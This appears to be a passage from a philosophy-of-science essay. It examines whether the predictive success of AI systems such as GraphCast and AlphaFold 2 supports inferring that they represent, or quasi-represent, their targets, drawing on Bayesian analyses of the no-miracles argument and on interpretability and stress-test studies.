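Let T stand for "this theory is approximately true" and S for "this theory is successful". P(S | T) is then the probability that the theory is successful if it is approximately true. The argument has two premises, that P(S | T) is high and that P(S | not-T) is low. It concludes that P(T | S), the probability that a successful theory is approximately true, is high. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects these quantities:

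P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not-T) × P(not-T)].

The answer depends on P(T), the probability of the theory before considering its success, and the premises give no value for it. If P(S | T) is 0.9 and P(S | not-T) is 0.1, success raises the probability of a theory that starts at 50% to 90%, but raises that of a theory that starts at 1% to only about 8%, even though the premises hold equally well for both.

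People make the same mistake about medical tests. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time, for ill and healthy people alike. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* describes psychological studies that ask people how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. They most often answer 95%, which is correct only if half the population has it. If one person in a thousand has it, a population of 100,000 contains 100 ill people, of whom 95 test positive, and 99,900 healthy people, of whom 4,995 test positive, so fewer than 2% of the people who test positive have the disease. The share of the population that has the disease is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base rate fallacy.

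Howson (2013) argues in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* that the no-miracles argument commits this fallacy when stated in terms of probability, and sees no realistic hope of reviving it. A realist could add the premise that the theory was fairly probable to begin with. But anti-realists don't accept that premise, so adding it assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy*, a 2022 conference abstract, defends the argument by saying that a person can neglect a base rate only if they have access to it. Doctors can look up how common a disease is, but no one has such a figure for the proportion of scientific theories that are true. This may clear realists of the fallacy in the strict sense, but without a base rate the formula still allows P(T | S) to take almost any value. The abstract concedes that a legitimate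 concern about the argument remains.

### Counting successes across a field

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way round the problem in 2018, formalising an idea that Cornelis Menke and Leah Henderson had also put forward. They treat the theory as one of many in a field and use information about how successful the others have been. Nobody can observe how many theories in a field are true, but scientists can, at least in principle, count how many are successful. Let R be the finding that a certain proportion of the theories checked so far are successful. If we pick a theory at random from the field, that proportion is a natural estimate of the probability that it succeeds.

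A successful theory is either approximately true or not, so the overall rate of success is a mixture of two rates:

P(S | R) = P(S | T, R) × P(T | R) + P(S | not-T, R) × [1 − P(T | R)].

Rearranging this gives the quantity that was missing:

P(T | R) = [P(S | R) − P(S | not-T, R)] / [P(S | T, R) − P(S | not-T, R)].

In an example from Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, approximately true theories succeed with probability 0.9, other theories succeed with probability 0.1, and 30% of all theories in the field succeed. The prior probability that a theory is approximately true is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. Given that a theory succeeds, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of (0.9 × 0.25) / 0.3, or 0.75, that it is approximately true. So the argument can work in a field where most theories fail.

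It can't work in every field, however. If the overall success rate is 15% and the other figures stay the same, the prior falls to 0.05 / 0.8, or 0.0625, and a successful theory is only 37.5% likely to be approximately true. With these figures, a successful theory is more likely than not to be approximately true only if more than 18% of the theories in its field succeed. A success rate below 10% would give a negative prior, which is impossible, so anyone who found a field with such a rate would have to conclude that theories that are not approximately true succeed less than 10% of the time.

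The frequency version therefore replaces an assumption about how many theories are true with an observation and two assumptions about how often true and false theories succeed. That helps, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed success rate of false theories. In the field where 30% of theories succeed, if false theories succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%, the prior drops to about 8%, and a successful theory is about 23% likely to be approximately true. An anti-realist who thinks that false theories often succeed will insist on a figure like 25%. Larry Laudan made the historical case for such a view in 1981, using theories that were successful in their day but that scientists have since rejected. Counting successes doesn't settle this dispute, because the count doesn't separate the successes of true theories from those of false ones.

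### From theories to AI systems

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted Dawid and Hartmann's version of the argument for AI. A network contains no sentences, so it is hard to see what in it could be true or approximately true. They therefore replace approximate truth with accurate representation, which they regard as the more general notion, since a true sentence is one kind of faithful representation and a good map is another. Physicists already judge many of their models this way. For example, they would not call the equations for a simple pendulum true of the mechanism in a grandfather clock, but they would call a model that adds friction and a regular push more accurate.

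Networks also contain no theories that anyone can easily pick out. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) answer that predictive success rarely depends on a theory alone. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He used Newton's law of gravitation, observations, estimates of the planets' masses, an idealised model of the solar system and mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets that is far from true in general, to guess the new planet's distance. It would be odd to credit Newton's law alone with the discovery, or to conclude from it that the Titius–Bode law must be approximately true. Rowbottom et al. think that the traditional argument, properly understood, supports the accuracy of everything that went into a prediction, taken as a whole.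 A similar claim about AI requires only that whatever the system uses to get from inputs to outputs is accurate, even if nobody can divide it into theories, data and approximations.

The allowance for luck and for false parts makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative. A network could be accurate "on the whole" and still contain something like the Titius–Bode law, and the argument wouldn't help anyone find it.

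With these changes made, the argument concerns any predictive AI system that scientists use. F is the proportion of such systems, among those that someone has checked, that are empirically successful:

1. Given F, a system that accurately represents the targets of its task is very likely to be successful.
2. Given F, a system that does not accurately represent them is unlikely to be successful.
3. Therefore, given F, a successful system very probably represents its targets accurately.

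Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel don't put numbers on the premises, but they find them natural for many successful systems, including AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. They think the argument also covers programs that are much easier to read, such as decision trees, which reach their answers through a series of if–then rules. If a tree predicts well, its rules plausibly capture real relationships among the things it makes predictions about.

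### Why Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel weakened the conclusion

In the abstract of the 2025 AI & Humanity Lab talk, Rowbottom promised an argument that "really is" at least as plausible as the traditional one. The emphasis suggests that the 2024 argument was less plausible, and one obvious weakness concerns aboutness. When physicists write down a theory of electrons, few people doubt that it is about electrons. Realists and anti-realists dispute whether to believe it. But whether a network's states are about anything is an open question. Someone who infers accurate representation from a network's success therefore has to establish both aboutness and accuracy, while a traditional realist has to establish only the equivalent of accuracy. Success is no evidence of aboutness, since the forecasts would be just as good without it.

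The revised argument in *Explaining AI's successes* has the same form as the old one but a different conclusion. In Pizzochero and Ratti's restatement, a system that quasi-represents the targets of its task is very likely to succeed, and a system that does not is unlikely to, so a successful system probably quasi-represents its targets. As before, each probability takes into account how often systems in the domain succeed.

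An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the change. Suppose a field has 1,000 AI systems: 100 represent their targets accurately, 300 have the same kind of structure, fit and role in processing but no aboutness, and 600 have neither the right structure nor aboutness. Systems with the right structure succeed 90% of the time, with or without aboutness, and the others succeed 10% of the time.

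| Invented example | Systems | Successful systems | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate representation | 100 | 90 | 21% |
| Same structure, no aboutness | 300 | 270 | 64% |
| Neither | 600 | 60 | 14% |

A successful system in this field has a 21% chance of representing its targets accurately. On the inclusive reading, where every representation is also a quasi-representation, it has an 86% chance of quasi-representing them. The 2024 argument fails here because its second premise, that systems are unlikely to succeed if they don't represent their targets accurately, is false. Of the 900 such systems, 330 (37%) succeed. The second premise of the revised argument covers only the 600 systems that lack the right structure, and 10% of them succeed.

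Predictive success doesn't make it more likely that a system has aboutness. For every system with aboutness, there are three that differ only in lacking it, and the ratio is the same among systems that predict successfully. A philosopher who starts out thinking that aboutness is rare in networks therefore has no reason to change their mind after seeing good forecasts.

Another reason to prefer the weaker conclusion comes from *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, which argues that accounts of representation based on people's inferences have trouble with generic deep networks. These accounts must either restrict the relevant inferences to practices that the networks don't exhibit or broaden them so much that the concept of representation becomes nearly trivial. The revised argument avoids this problem because it doesn't claim that the networks represent anything.

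If we keep weakening the conclusion, however, we learn less from a system's success. Suppose we relaxed the definition until half of the 600 systems in the bottom row, and half of their successes, also counted as having quasi-representations. A successful system would then be 93% likely to have them, up from 86%. But 70% of all systems would have them, up from 40%, so success would be much weaker evidence that a system had them. If every system had them, success would be no evidence at all.

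### Which systems to count

The argument depends on how often AI systems succeed, and that rate depends on which systems are counted. Counting only the systems that scientists have described in print would give a far higher rate than counting networks in general, because researchers rarely publish a network that doesn't work.

Another invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose researchers in a field have trained 1,600 networks, 100 with the right inner structure and 1,500 without it. The success rates are again 90% and 10%, so 90 networks with the structure succeed and 150 without it do. In total, 240 networks (15%) succeed, and 37.5% of those have the right structure. Now suppose the researchers publish all 240 successes but only 80 of the failures, so that three-quarters of the published networks are successful. Anyone who put 75% into the formula as the overall success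 rate, along with 0.9 and 0.1, would calculate a 97.5% probability that a successful network had the right structure.

The successful networks haven't changed, so the true figure is still 37.5%. The mistake is to combine the success rate among published networks with a figure of 0.1 that held only for all networks. Nearly all the published failures lack the right structure, but so do 150 of the published successes, and about two-thirds of the published networks without the right structure are successful. Scientists' tendency to use AI systems that predict well has a similar effect, because a domain limited to systems used in science already excludes many failures.

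The argument also depends on the standard for success. If a forecast counts as successful whenever it beats a guess, nearly every trained network will succeed, including many with the wrong inner structure. A stricter standard will exclude some networks with the right structure too, and it helps the argument only if it excludes those with the wrong structure much more often. It is also unclear what counts as one system. In their experiment on cancer images, Pizzochero and Ratti trained the same design five times with different random starting weights, and all five networks did well. Someone could count these as five successes or as one.

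These problems also affect scientific theories. Historians can't recover every theory that a scientist thought of and discarded, but an engineer can train a thousand networks and record what happens to each. Researchers could therefore measure the overall success rate for a chosen type of network and task. The success rate of networks with the wrong structure is harder to find, because someone has to look inside the networks to identify them.

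### Training as a rival explanation

In 1980 the anti-realist Bas van Fraassen offered an explanation of scientific success that doesn't mention truth. He argued that current theories are successful because scientists drop the ones that fail, much as animals are well adapted because the poorly adapted ones did not survive.

Jarrett Leplin replied in 1997 with a comparison to tennis. The rounds that the Wimbledon finalists had to win explain why the final contains excellent players, but not why these two people play so well. To explain that, we would have to cite their fitness, technique and decisions on court. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel add that a player who stayed away from the tournament for political reasons might be just as good, and that the same qualities would explain why.

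For AI, the rival explanation is that a network predicts well because training adjusted its weights until it did. Training is more like coaching than a tournament, since it changes the network and does not just eliminate weaker ones. But Leplin's reply still applies, because coaching explains how a player came to have a good serve, and the serve explains why the opponent can't return it. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel imagine AlphaFold 2 coming into existence fully formed on its developer's computers, without any training. It would predict protein structures just as well, so something about its present state must explain why.

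Pizzochero and Ratti, replying directly to both the 2024 and the 2026 papers, give a stronger version of the objection about training. They start from the philosopher Roger White's distinction between accommodating data and predicting it. A theory accommodates the data that someone built it to yield, and predicts any other data it yields. Many philosophers think that prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does, because a theory adjusted to fit the facts would fit them whether or not it was true.

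Engineers call any output of a network a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most of these outputs are closer to accommodations. Training selects one setting of the weights from all those the design allows, and it selects on patterns in the data, not on each image separately. So if a new image comes from the same hospital as the training images and has all the same patterns, training already selected for the correct answer to it. An image from another hospital shares only some of the patterns, so a correct answer to it is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction. A pure prediction would need an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer to it would be luck.

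To measure where an output falls between the extremes, they use the network's encoding of each image, a list of 512 numbers. Their prediction score is the average distance in this encoding between a new image and its nearest neighbours among the training images, scaled so that 0 means an exact match and 1 means nothing in common. Using ten neighbours, the median score was 0.11 for images from the second hospital that the network classified correctly, and the highest was 0.36. Images that it classified wrongly had a median of 0.19. Among the correctly classified images, the network was less confident the further an image lay from the training images, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between score and confidence.

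They found something similar in ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that Meta trained on protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, at least five years after the model's training data, hid 15% of the amino acids in each and had the model fill in the gaps. For the 5,583 gaps that it filled correctly, the median score was 0.17, again with ten neighbours. They could compare the proteins with only a sample of 10,000 training sequences, which would if anything have lowered the scores. New proteins are mostly relatives of old ones, so even proteins that nobody had catalogued in 2021 were fairly similar to those in the training data.

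Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that defenders of the no miracles argument face a dilemma. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, AI systems hardly ever achieve it, so the premise that accurate systems are very likely to succeed is false. If success includes correct answers that are mostly accommodations, training explains it and no further explanation is needed.

The two explanations don't have to compete, which weakens the dilemma. On Pizzochero and Ratti's own account, training explains the correct answers because the network picked up patterns that recur in the new images. A network that uses such a pattern to classify new images has an internal state that fits something in its data, and Pizzochero and Ratti themselves take quasi-representations to be close to these patterns. Their explanation therefore includes something very like what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want to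 infer, and Leplin could say that training explains how the network acquired it.

Their objection is stronger against the premise that systems without the right structure rarely succeed. A network that relied on the staining would have the wrong structure for detecting cancer, but we would still expect it to succeed on slides from the training hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti classify correct answers at a second hospital as mostly accommodation, yet they accept that such success raises confidence that a network has captured the intended target. The argument therefore depends less on whether a success was novel than on whether a system with the wrong structure would also have succeeded.

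### Success from dense data

A system might also do well because its training data left few gaps. A simple forecaster could store every past day on record, find the one most like today and predict whatever weather came next. It would contain no general account of how weather develops, but with enough days on record, it would always find one almost exactly like today.

The number of days needed depends mainly on how many things can vary. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature depends on one measurement between 0 and 1, and that it changes by at most 40 degrees per unit of that measurement. If the forecaster has 100 evenly spaced examples, every possible value is within 0.005 of an example, so the forecast is never off by more than 0.2 degrees. The same spacing would require a million examples for three measurements and 10²⁰ for ten. Photographs vary in far more ways than that, so a system that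 handles new ones well can't be relying on complete coverage.

Training data may not need to cover every possible input, since real inputs fill only a tiny part of that space. Slides of lymph nodes look much like other slides of lymph nodes, and new proteins resemble their relatives. Pizzochero and Ratti found low distance scores, which seem to confirm that networks work where training data are dense, but they measured distance in the network's learned encoding, where two images are close if the network treats them alike. Two slides with different stains may differ in almost every pixel and still be close in the encoding. Their closeness then results from the network's inner structure, so it can't explain the network's success without that structure. To show that dense data were enough, someone would have to find that the new images were also close to old ones in their raw pixels, or that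 a program that only looks up similar cases did equally well.

Even the forecaster that looks up past days relies on a fit with the world. It succeeds only because days with similar recorded measurements tend to be followed by similar weather, and it would fail if the outcomes in its records were shuffled. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related point about neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network trained on randomised data may memorise it, but it never learns to generalise, meaning to use regularities in the training data to deal with new cases. They hold that networks generalise to the extent that they learn or approximate structure that the data inherited from the world. On a thin notion of quasi-representation, then, success through dense data does little to weaken the argument, because the stored days and the rule for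 comparing them already fit the weather to some degree. On a thicker notion, which requires a match with the processes that produce the weather, the forecaster succeeds without quasi-representing its target, and the more such systems there are, the weaker the inference from success to quasi-representation becomes.

Outputs alone don't reveal which kind of system someone has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps, layer by layer. Similarly, two networks can predict equally well through different steps. In some experiments, researchers have found networks that predict well but have the wrong inner structure, and how common these are bears directly on the second premise.

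### A comparison with the traditional argument

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel write that the traditional argument and the one for AI "stand or fall together", and add in a footnote that they have not argued that either is sound. The revised argument in *Explaining AI’s successes* is likewise meant to have the same force as no-miracles reasoning has in the traditional case, which might be none. A reader who agrees with Howson about base rates, or with Laudan about the history of science, can accept all of this without believing that successful networks contain quasi-representations.

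The comparison can also work against realists. If the two arguments are equally good, anyone who is sure that the AI argument has a false conclusion should reject the traditional argument too. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel mention that anti-realists could use their argument as a reduction to absurdity. That was a real option in 2024, when the conclusion was that programs like AlphaFold 2 accurately represent their targets. Some philosophers of science would rule that out because nothing inside the program has intentions. The revised conclusion, which is about quasi-representations, is harder to dismiss as absurd, so the anti-realist's reduction is weaker.

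Pizzochero and Ratti give a reason to doubt that the arguments are equally good. Einstein's choice of general relativity was constrained both by data and by principles such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and these principles contributed to the prediction that the Sun would bend starlight. The constraints on a typical network are generic, and its output for a new case comes almost entirely from patterns in its training data. If so, a false theory of gravity would be less likely to predict the bending correctly than a network with the wrong structure would be to classify a familiar kind of slide correctly. Success would then be better evidence that the theory is true than that the network has the right structure.

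How far this applies depends on the system. AlphaFold 2 has built-in geometrical constraints that any possible molecule must satisfy, which makes it a little more like a theory than a generic network is. A physicist can also adjust a theory to fit known results, and that fit is no better evidence than a network's success on familiar slides. The fairest comparison would therefore match a theory's novel predictions with a network's successes after a large change in conditions, and the theory's fit to old data with the network's results on data similar to its training data.

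## GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 as test cases

Weather and protein folding are useful tests of the argument from success because scientists already have theories of both and can compare a network's internal states with those theories. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, to illustrate how quasi-representations might support accurate predictions. The 2024 version of the argument used AlphaFold 2.

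### How GraphCast makes a forecast

A conventional weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Higgs (2026) points out that physical laws constrain such a model, whereas an AI model must learn its internal representations from examples of past weather. GraphCast's examples came from ERA5, a record of about 40 years of weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model.

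GraphCast takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier. Each state covers a grid of 1,038,240 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart in latitude and longitude. Each point has five surface values, such as the temperature near the ground, and six others, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 values per point, or about 236 million per state.

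An encoder then condenses these numbers onto a coarser mesh, with a spacing of about one degree according to *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024). The designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and divided every triangle into four, six times over. The resulting mesh has 40,962 corners, or nodes, roughly one for every 25 grid points. It also keeps the edges from every earlier round of division, so its edges range from about 100 kilometres to thousands of kilometres long. Each node holds a list of 512 numbers.

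The main part of the calculation is called message passing. For each edge, a small network computes a message from the numbers at both ends and some numbers that belong to the edge itself. Each node adds up its incoming messages, and another small network, g, works out how the node should change:

new state = old state + g(old state, sum of incoming messages).

GraphCast does this 16 times, with different weights each time. Conditions at one node can affect its neighbours in the first round and, through the long edges, much of the globe within a few more rounds.

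Finally, a decoder converts the mesh data back into a forecast on the original grid, six hours ahead. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast runs the process 40 times, feeding its own output back in after each step. From the third step on, it works entirely from its own forecasts, so early errors can grow.

In 2023, Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast and the leading physics-based system at the time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a level of the atmosphere and a number of days ahead. Newer systems have since overtaken it. According to AI World, GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces 50 alternative 15-day forecasts in eight minutes and outperformed ECMWF's own set of alternative forecasts on 97.4% of targets. Aurora, trained on more than a million hours of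 data, also covers air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. ECMWF now runs AI models in its routine forecasting.

### States inside GraphCast that fit the weather

GraphCast's input and output grids contain temperatures and winds because its designers set them up that way. Its hidden states are the 512 numbers at each node after each round of message passing, and nobody decided in advance what these numbers should correspond to. If GraphCast contains hidden quasi-representations of the weather, they must be patterns among these numbers.

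MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, searched for such patterns after the eighth round, halfway through the calculation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each node's state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. The version they examined most closely had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any node.

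One feature is active mainly where there are tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette compared it with maps on which volunteers had marked the storms of 2019 to 2021, when about one node in 10,000 was inside a storm. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of storm nodes the feature finds with the share of nodes it flags that are in storms. The feature scored 0.48 out of a possible 1, the same as a detector that found 48% of the storm nodes and was right about 48% of the nodes it flagged. The best single number among the original 512 scored only 0.01.

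Two other features grow and shrink over the year with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast has no sea-ice data in its inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the atmosphere, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. A simpler possibility is that the features follow cold polar air, since GraphCast's inputs include temperature and the time of year, and cold air spreads and retreats roughly as the ice does.

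Some features correspond to nothing in the atmosphere. MacMillan and Ouellette call these "grid-locked", because they follow the layout of the mesh, where some nodes have long-range edges and others don't. The search also turned up no good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary weather system obstructs the usual flow for days. The best candidate had an F1 score of 0.1.

As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the search on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The copy's features also had daily and yearly rhythms, because the input weather data has them, but they mostly marked particular regions of the globe. A feature that merely rises every summer is therefore poor evidence that training produced a state that fits anything. The cyclone feature is better evidence, because it follows individual storms as they move.

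### Strengthening a hurricane from the inside

A quasi-representation also needs a role in processing, so MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether changing the cyclone feature changed the forecast. They ran a ten-day GraphCast forecast from midday on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. At each of the 40 steps, they raised or lowered the feature by 5%, 10% or 50% and left the rest of the calculation alone. Raising it produced a stronger storm with lower central pressure, and lowering it produced a weaker one, while the storm's path stayed roughly the same. Only the 50% increase produced a physically impossible storm. Other cyclones responded similarly.

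They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed a rule that links a hurricane's winds to its pressure. Air circling the centre tends to fly outwards, and the pressure difference holds it in:

g × slope = v²/r + f × v.

Here v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires a slope of about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind 20% stronger, at 60 metres per second, requires a slope of about 7.8 metres per kilometre, which is about 42% steeper. A network that increased everything near the storm by the same percentage would break this rule. In the altered forecasts, wind and pressure stayed in balance except at extreme settings.

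The feature therefore has the structure, fit and role that a quasi-representation of a cyclone needs, though the fit is rough. The feature may not be what keeps wind and pressure in balance. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change, in which case the balance depends on the whole network.

To see how the forecast develops from one round of message passing to the next, Beylich, Tempest and Craig, in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, send GraphCast's unfinished states straight to its decoder, which turns each into a weather map. In separate slides, Craig reports that three versions of GraphCast change large-scale weather first and smaller details later. Craig hypothesizes that the states move towards the minimum of a learned quantity similar to free energy in physics. If so, a state halfway through the calculation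 would be closer to a rough estimate of the weather six hours ahead, and would not correspond to the weather three hours ahead.

GraphCast would then contain states that fit the atmosphere but would make its forecasts using different equations from the ones meteorologists use. Pizzochero and Ratti use the term "novelty by rivalry" for cases where a model connects inputs to outputs through patterns other than those an existing theory relies on. But the evidence for Craig's hypothesis is still weak, because many methods that refine a rough answer would also settle the large scales first.

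### Physics or regularities in the data

The physics-based model behind ERA5 enforces some of the balances found in real storms, so a network that imitated ERA5 closely would reproduce them too. Even a perfectly balanced storm in a GraphCast forecast would therefore not show that GraphCast had captured the physics of the atmosphere. A better test uses conditions that ERA5 does not contain.

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam ran such a test in 2024 on Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. They started from an average of many days' weather, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added one disturbance at a time. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the winds and waves that textbook theory predicts. When they changed only the pressure, the winds came into balance with it within about six hours. Weak low-pressure areas grew into Atlantic hurricanes only if the initial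 drop in pressure was more than about 5 hectopascals, or half a percent of normal pressure. No hurricane developed when they removed all moisture from the air, which theory also predicts, because hurricanes get their energy from moisture. This result is hard to explain as copying, because ERA5 has no examples of a completely dry atmosphere.

AI models do worse on storms stronger than those in their training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of another AI model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from one version's training data. That version forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others, but it could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. Other versions, trained without strong storms in one ocean basin but with them elsewhere, showed some skill in that basin. The network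 could apply patterns from one ocean to another but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, whereas a physics-based model uses the same equations for both.

AI weather models have similar trouble with other kinds of records. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 study in which Zhongwei Zhang and Sebastian Engelke compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, a variant of each, and Fuxi with HRES. The AI models were competitive in ordinary conditions, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. A state that fits storms or heatwaves only up to the intensities in the training data can still be a quasi-representation, but good average scores do not show where the fit ends.

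Realism also depends on scale. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, published by Springer Nature Research Communities, describes a test of GenCast by a team that included Jin-Ho Yoon. The team measured wind energy at the height of the jet stream and separated it into large and small patterns. Small differences between forecasts should grow over time, and in large weather systems they grew much as they do in the real atmosphere. According to the article, physical realism collapsed in patterns smaller than about 400 kilometres.

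GraphCast has trouble with small-scale weather too, partly because its designers trained it to minimise squared error. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other will stay dry. A forecaster who picks a town has a squared error of 0 when right and 100 + 100 = 200 when wrong, or 100 on average. One who forecasts 5 millimetres for both towns always has an error of 25 + 25 = 50. The second forecast gets the better score, even though it describes weather that will not happen. A network can therefore score better by being less realistic, which is a problem for any argument that infers a close fit with the world from high scores. The problem is smaller for large weather systems, whose positions are easier to forecast.

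### AlphaFold 2 and its pair matrix

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. It begins by lining up the protein's sequence with related sequences, many of them from other species. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, the amino acids there are often in contact, because a change in one can make a matching change in the other advantageous.

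The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on the aligned sequences together with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. A chain of 200 amino acids has 40,000 entries, each a list of numbers related to the pair's relative position. In any real shape, the distance from amino acid A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Evoformer therefore updates its entries in groups of three, which helps make them consistent with a single shape. The second part, the structure module, uses the results to move and rotate the amino acids step by step until they form a three-dimensional structure.

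In CASP14, a 2020 competition in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.

The pair matrix is a clearer candidate for a quasi-representation than anything in GraphCast's mesh. AlphaFold 2's designers assigned each entry to a known pair of amino acids and built the structure module to depend on the matrix. Training determined what the numbers in each entry fit, but the obvious answer is the pair's relative position. It would be surprising if AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes to within an atom's width from a matrix that fitted the real distances badly. It is much less clear what in the network, if anything, corresponds to the principles that determine how a given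 sequence folds.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 captures part of the physics. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures for proteins but withheld the related sequences it normally relies on. Its confidence scores separated good candidates from bad ones about as well as the best specialised methods. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned to approximate the energy of a folded protein, which is low when the structure is stable.

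Tests with physically implausible changes point the other way, although they used newer models. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems also predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids in the pocket of an enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. This removed most of what holds ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three other models still put it in the pocket. Even when bulky amino acids filled the pocket, the models tended to put ATP in the same place, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned where ATP goes in enzymes of this kind but didn't take enough account of the physical interactions that hold it there.

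The results from Roney and Ovchinnikov and from Masters are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown whether a model had captured the physics or relied on resemblance, because even newly catalogued proteins tend to be similar to those in the training data, as Pizzochero and Ratti found with ESM-2.

### Idealised models, toy models and theory-shaped networks

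Philosophers of science disagree about what, if anything, networks like these represent. Duede places models on a scale from fine-grained to highly idealised. In a fine-grained model, most of the parts have a meaning in terms of the target, as each coefficient does in a statistical formula that predicts weight from height and age. The lattice gas is a highly idealised model, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid in discrete steps. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces their large-scale flow well. Someone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of.

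Duede puts deep learning models near the idealised end. Their inputs and outputs stand for features of the target, but nobody has good reason to believe that their hidden units and weights do. This describes much of GraphCast well. The 7,000-kilometre edges in its mesh correspond to nothing in the atmosphere, and a meteorologist who took a grid-locked feature for a weather pattern would be making the same mistake as someone who took the lattice literally. But Duede was writing in 2023, before MacMillan and Ouellette found the cyclone feature. Their finding moves GraphCast towards the fine-grained end, though not far, because the few features with a clear meaning are a small share of the 4,096.

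Comparing networks with toy models supports a broader view of what networks can represent. A toy model is a very simple model that people use to learn about something real. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, counters on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour. The board ends up segregated even when each counter's preference is mild, and people can use this result to learn about real cities even though no city resembles the board. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that networks, much like toy models, can succeed without resembling their targets. Sullivan borrows James Nguyen's interpretive view, on which a model represents a target if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. For example, we can learn as much about a person from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary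 one, provided we know to invert the colours back.

GraphCast's decoder supplies a key of this kind for its finished forecasts. For its hidden states, Sullivan would expect two steps, from the numbers to features people can understand and then from those features to the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette's work partly provides both steps for cyclones. Sullivan also warns that without independent evidence linking a model to its target, the model may show only how something could happen. Strengthening Ida inside GraphCast shows how such a storm might develop, but meteorologists would need observations or a physics-based model to confirm that a real storm would develop that way.

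Schelling's model is useful largely because people can follow it on a checkerboard, which weakens the comparison between toy models and GraphCast. Nobody can follow how GraphCast's 36.7 million adjustable parameters produce a forecast. Sullivan accepts that the right key may be unknown for a given network, but if any undiscovered key would do, a network could very easily count as representing its target.

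In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval sets a stricter condition. Scientists who reason with an ordinary model characterise it, meaning that they interpret its parts using what they know about the target. People who use a generic network just read off its answers. Kieval thinks a network can still represent scientifically if its designers used theory to limit what it could learn. This "indirect characterization" gives scientists some reason to trust that the internal states follow real structure, even if they can't say what each state means.

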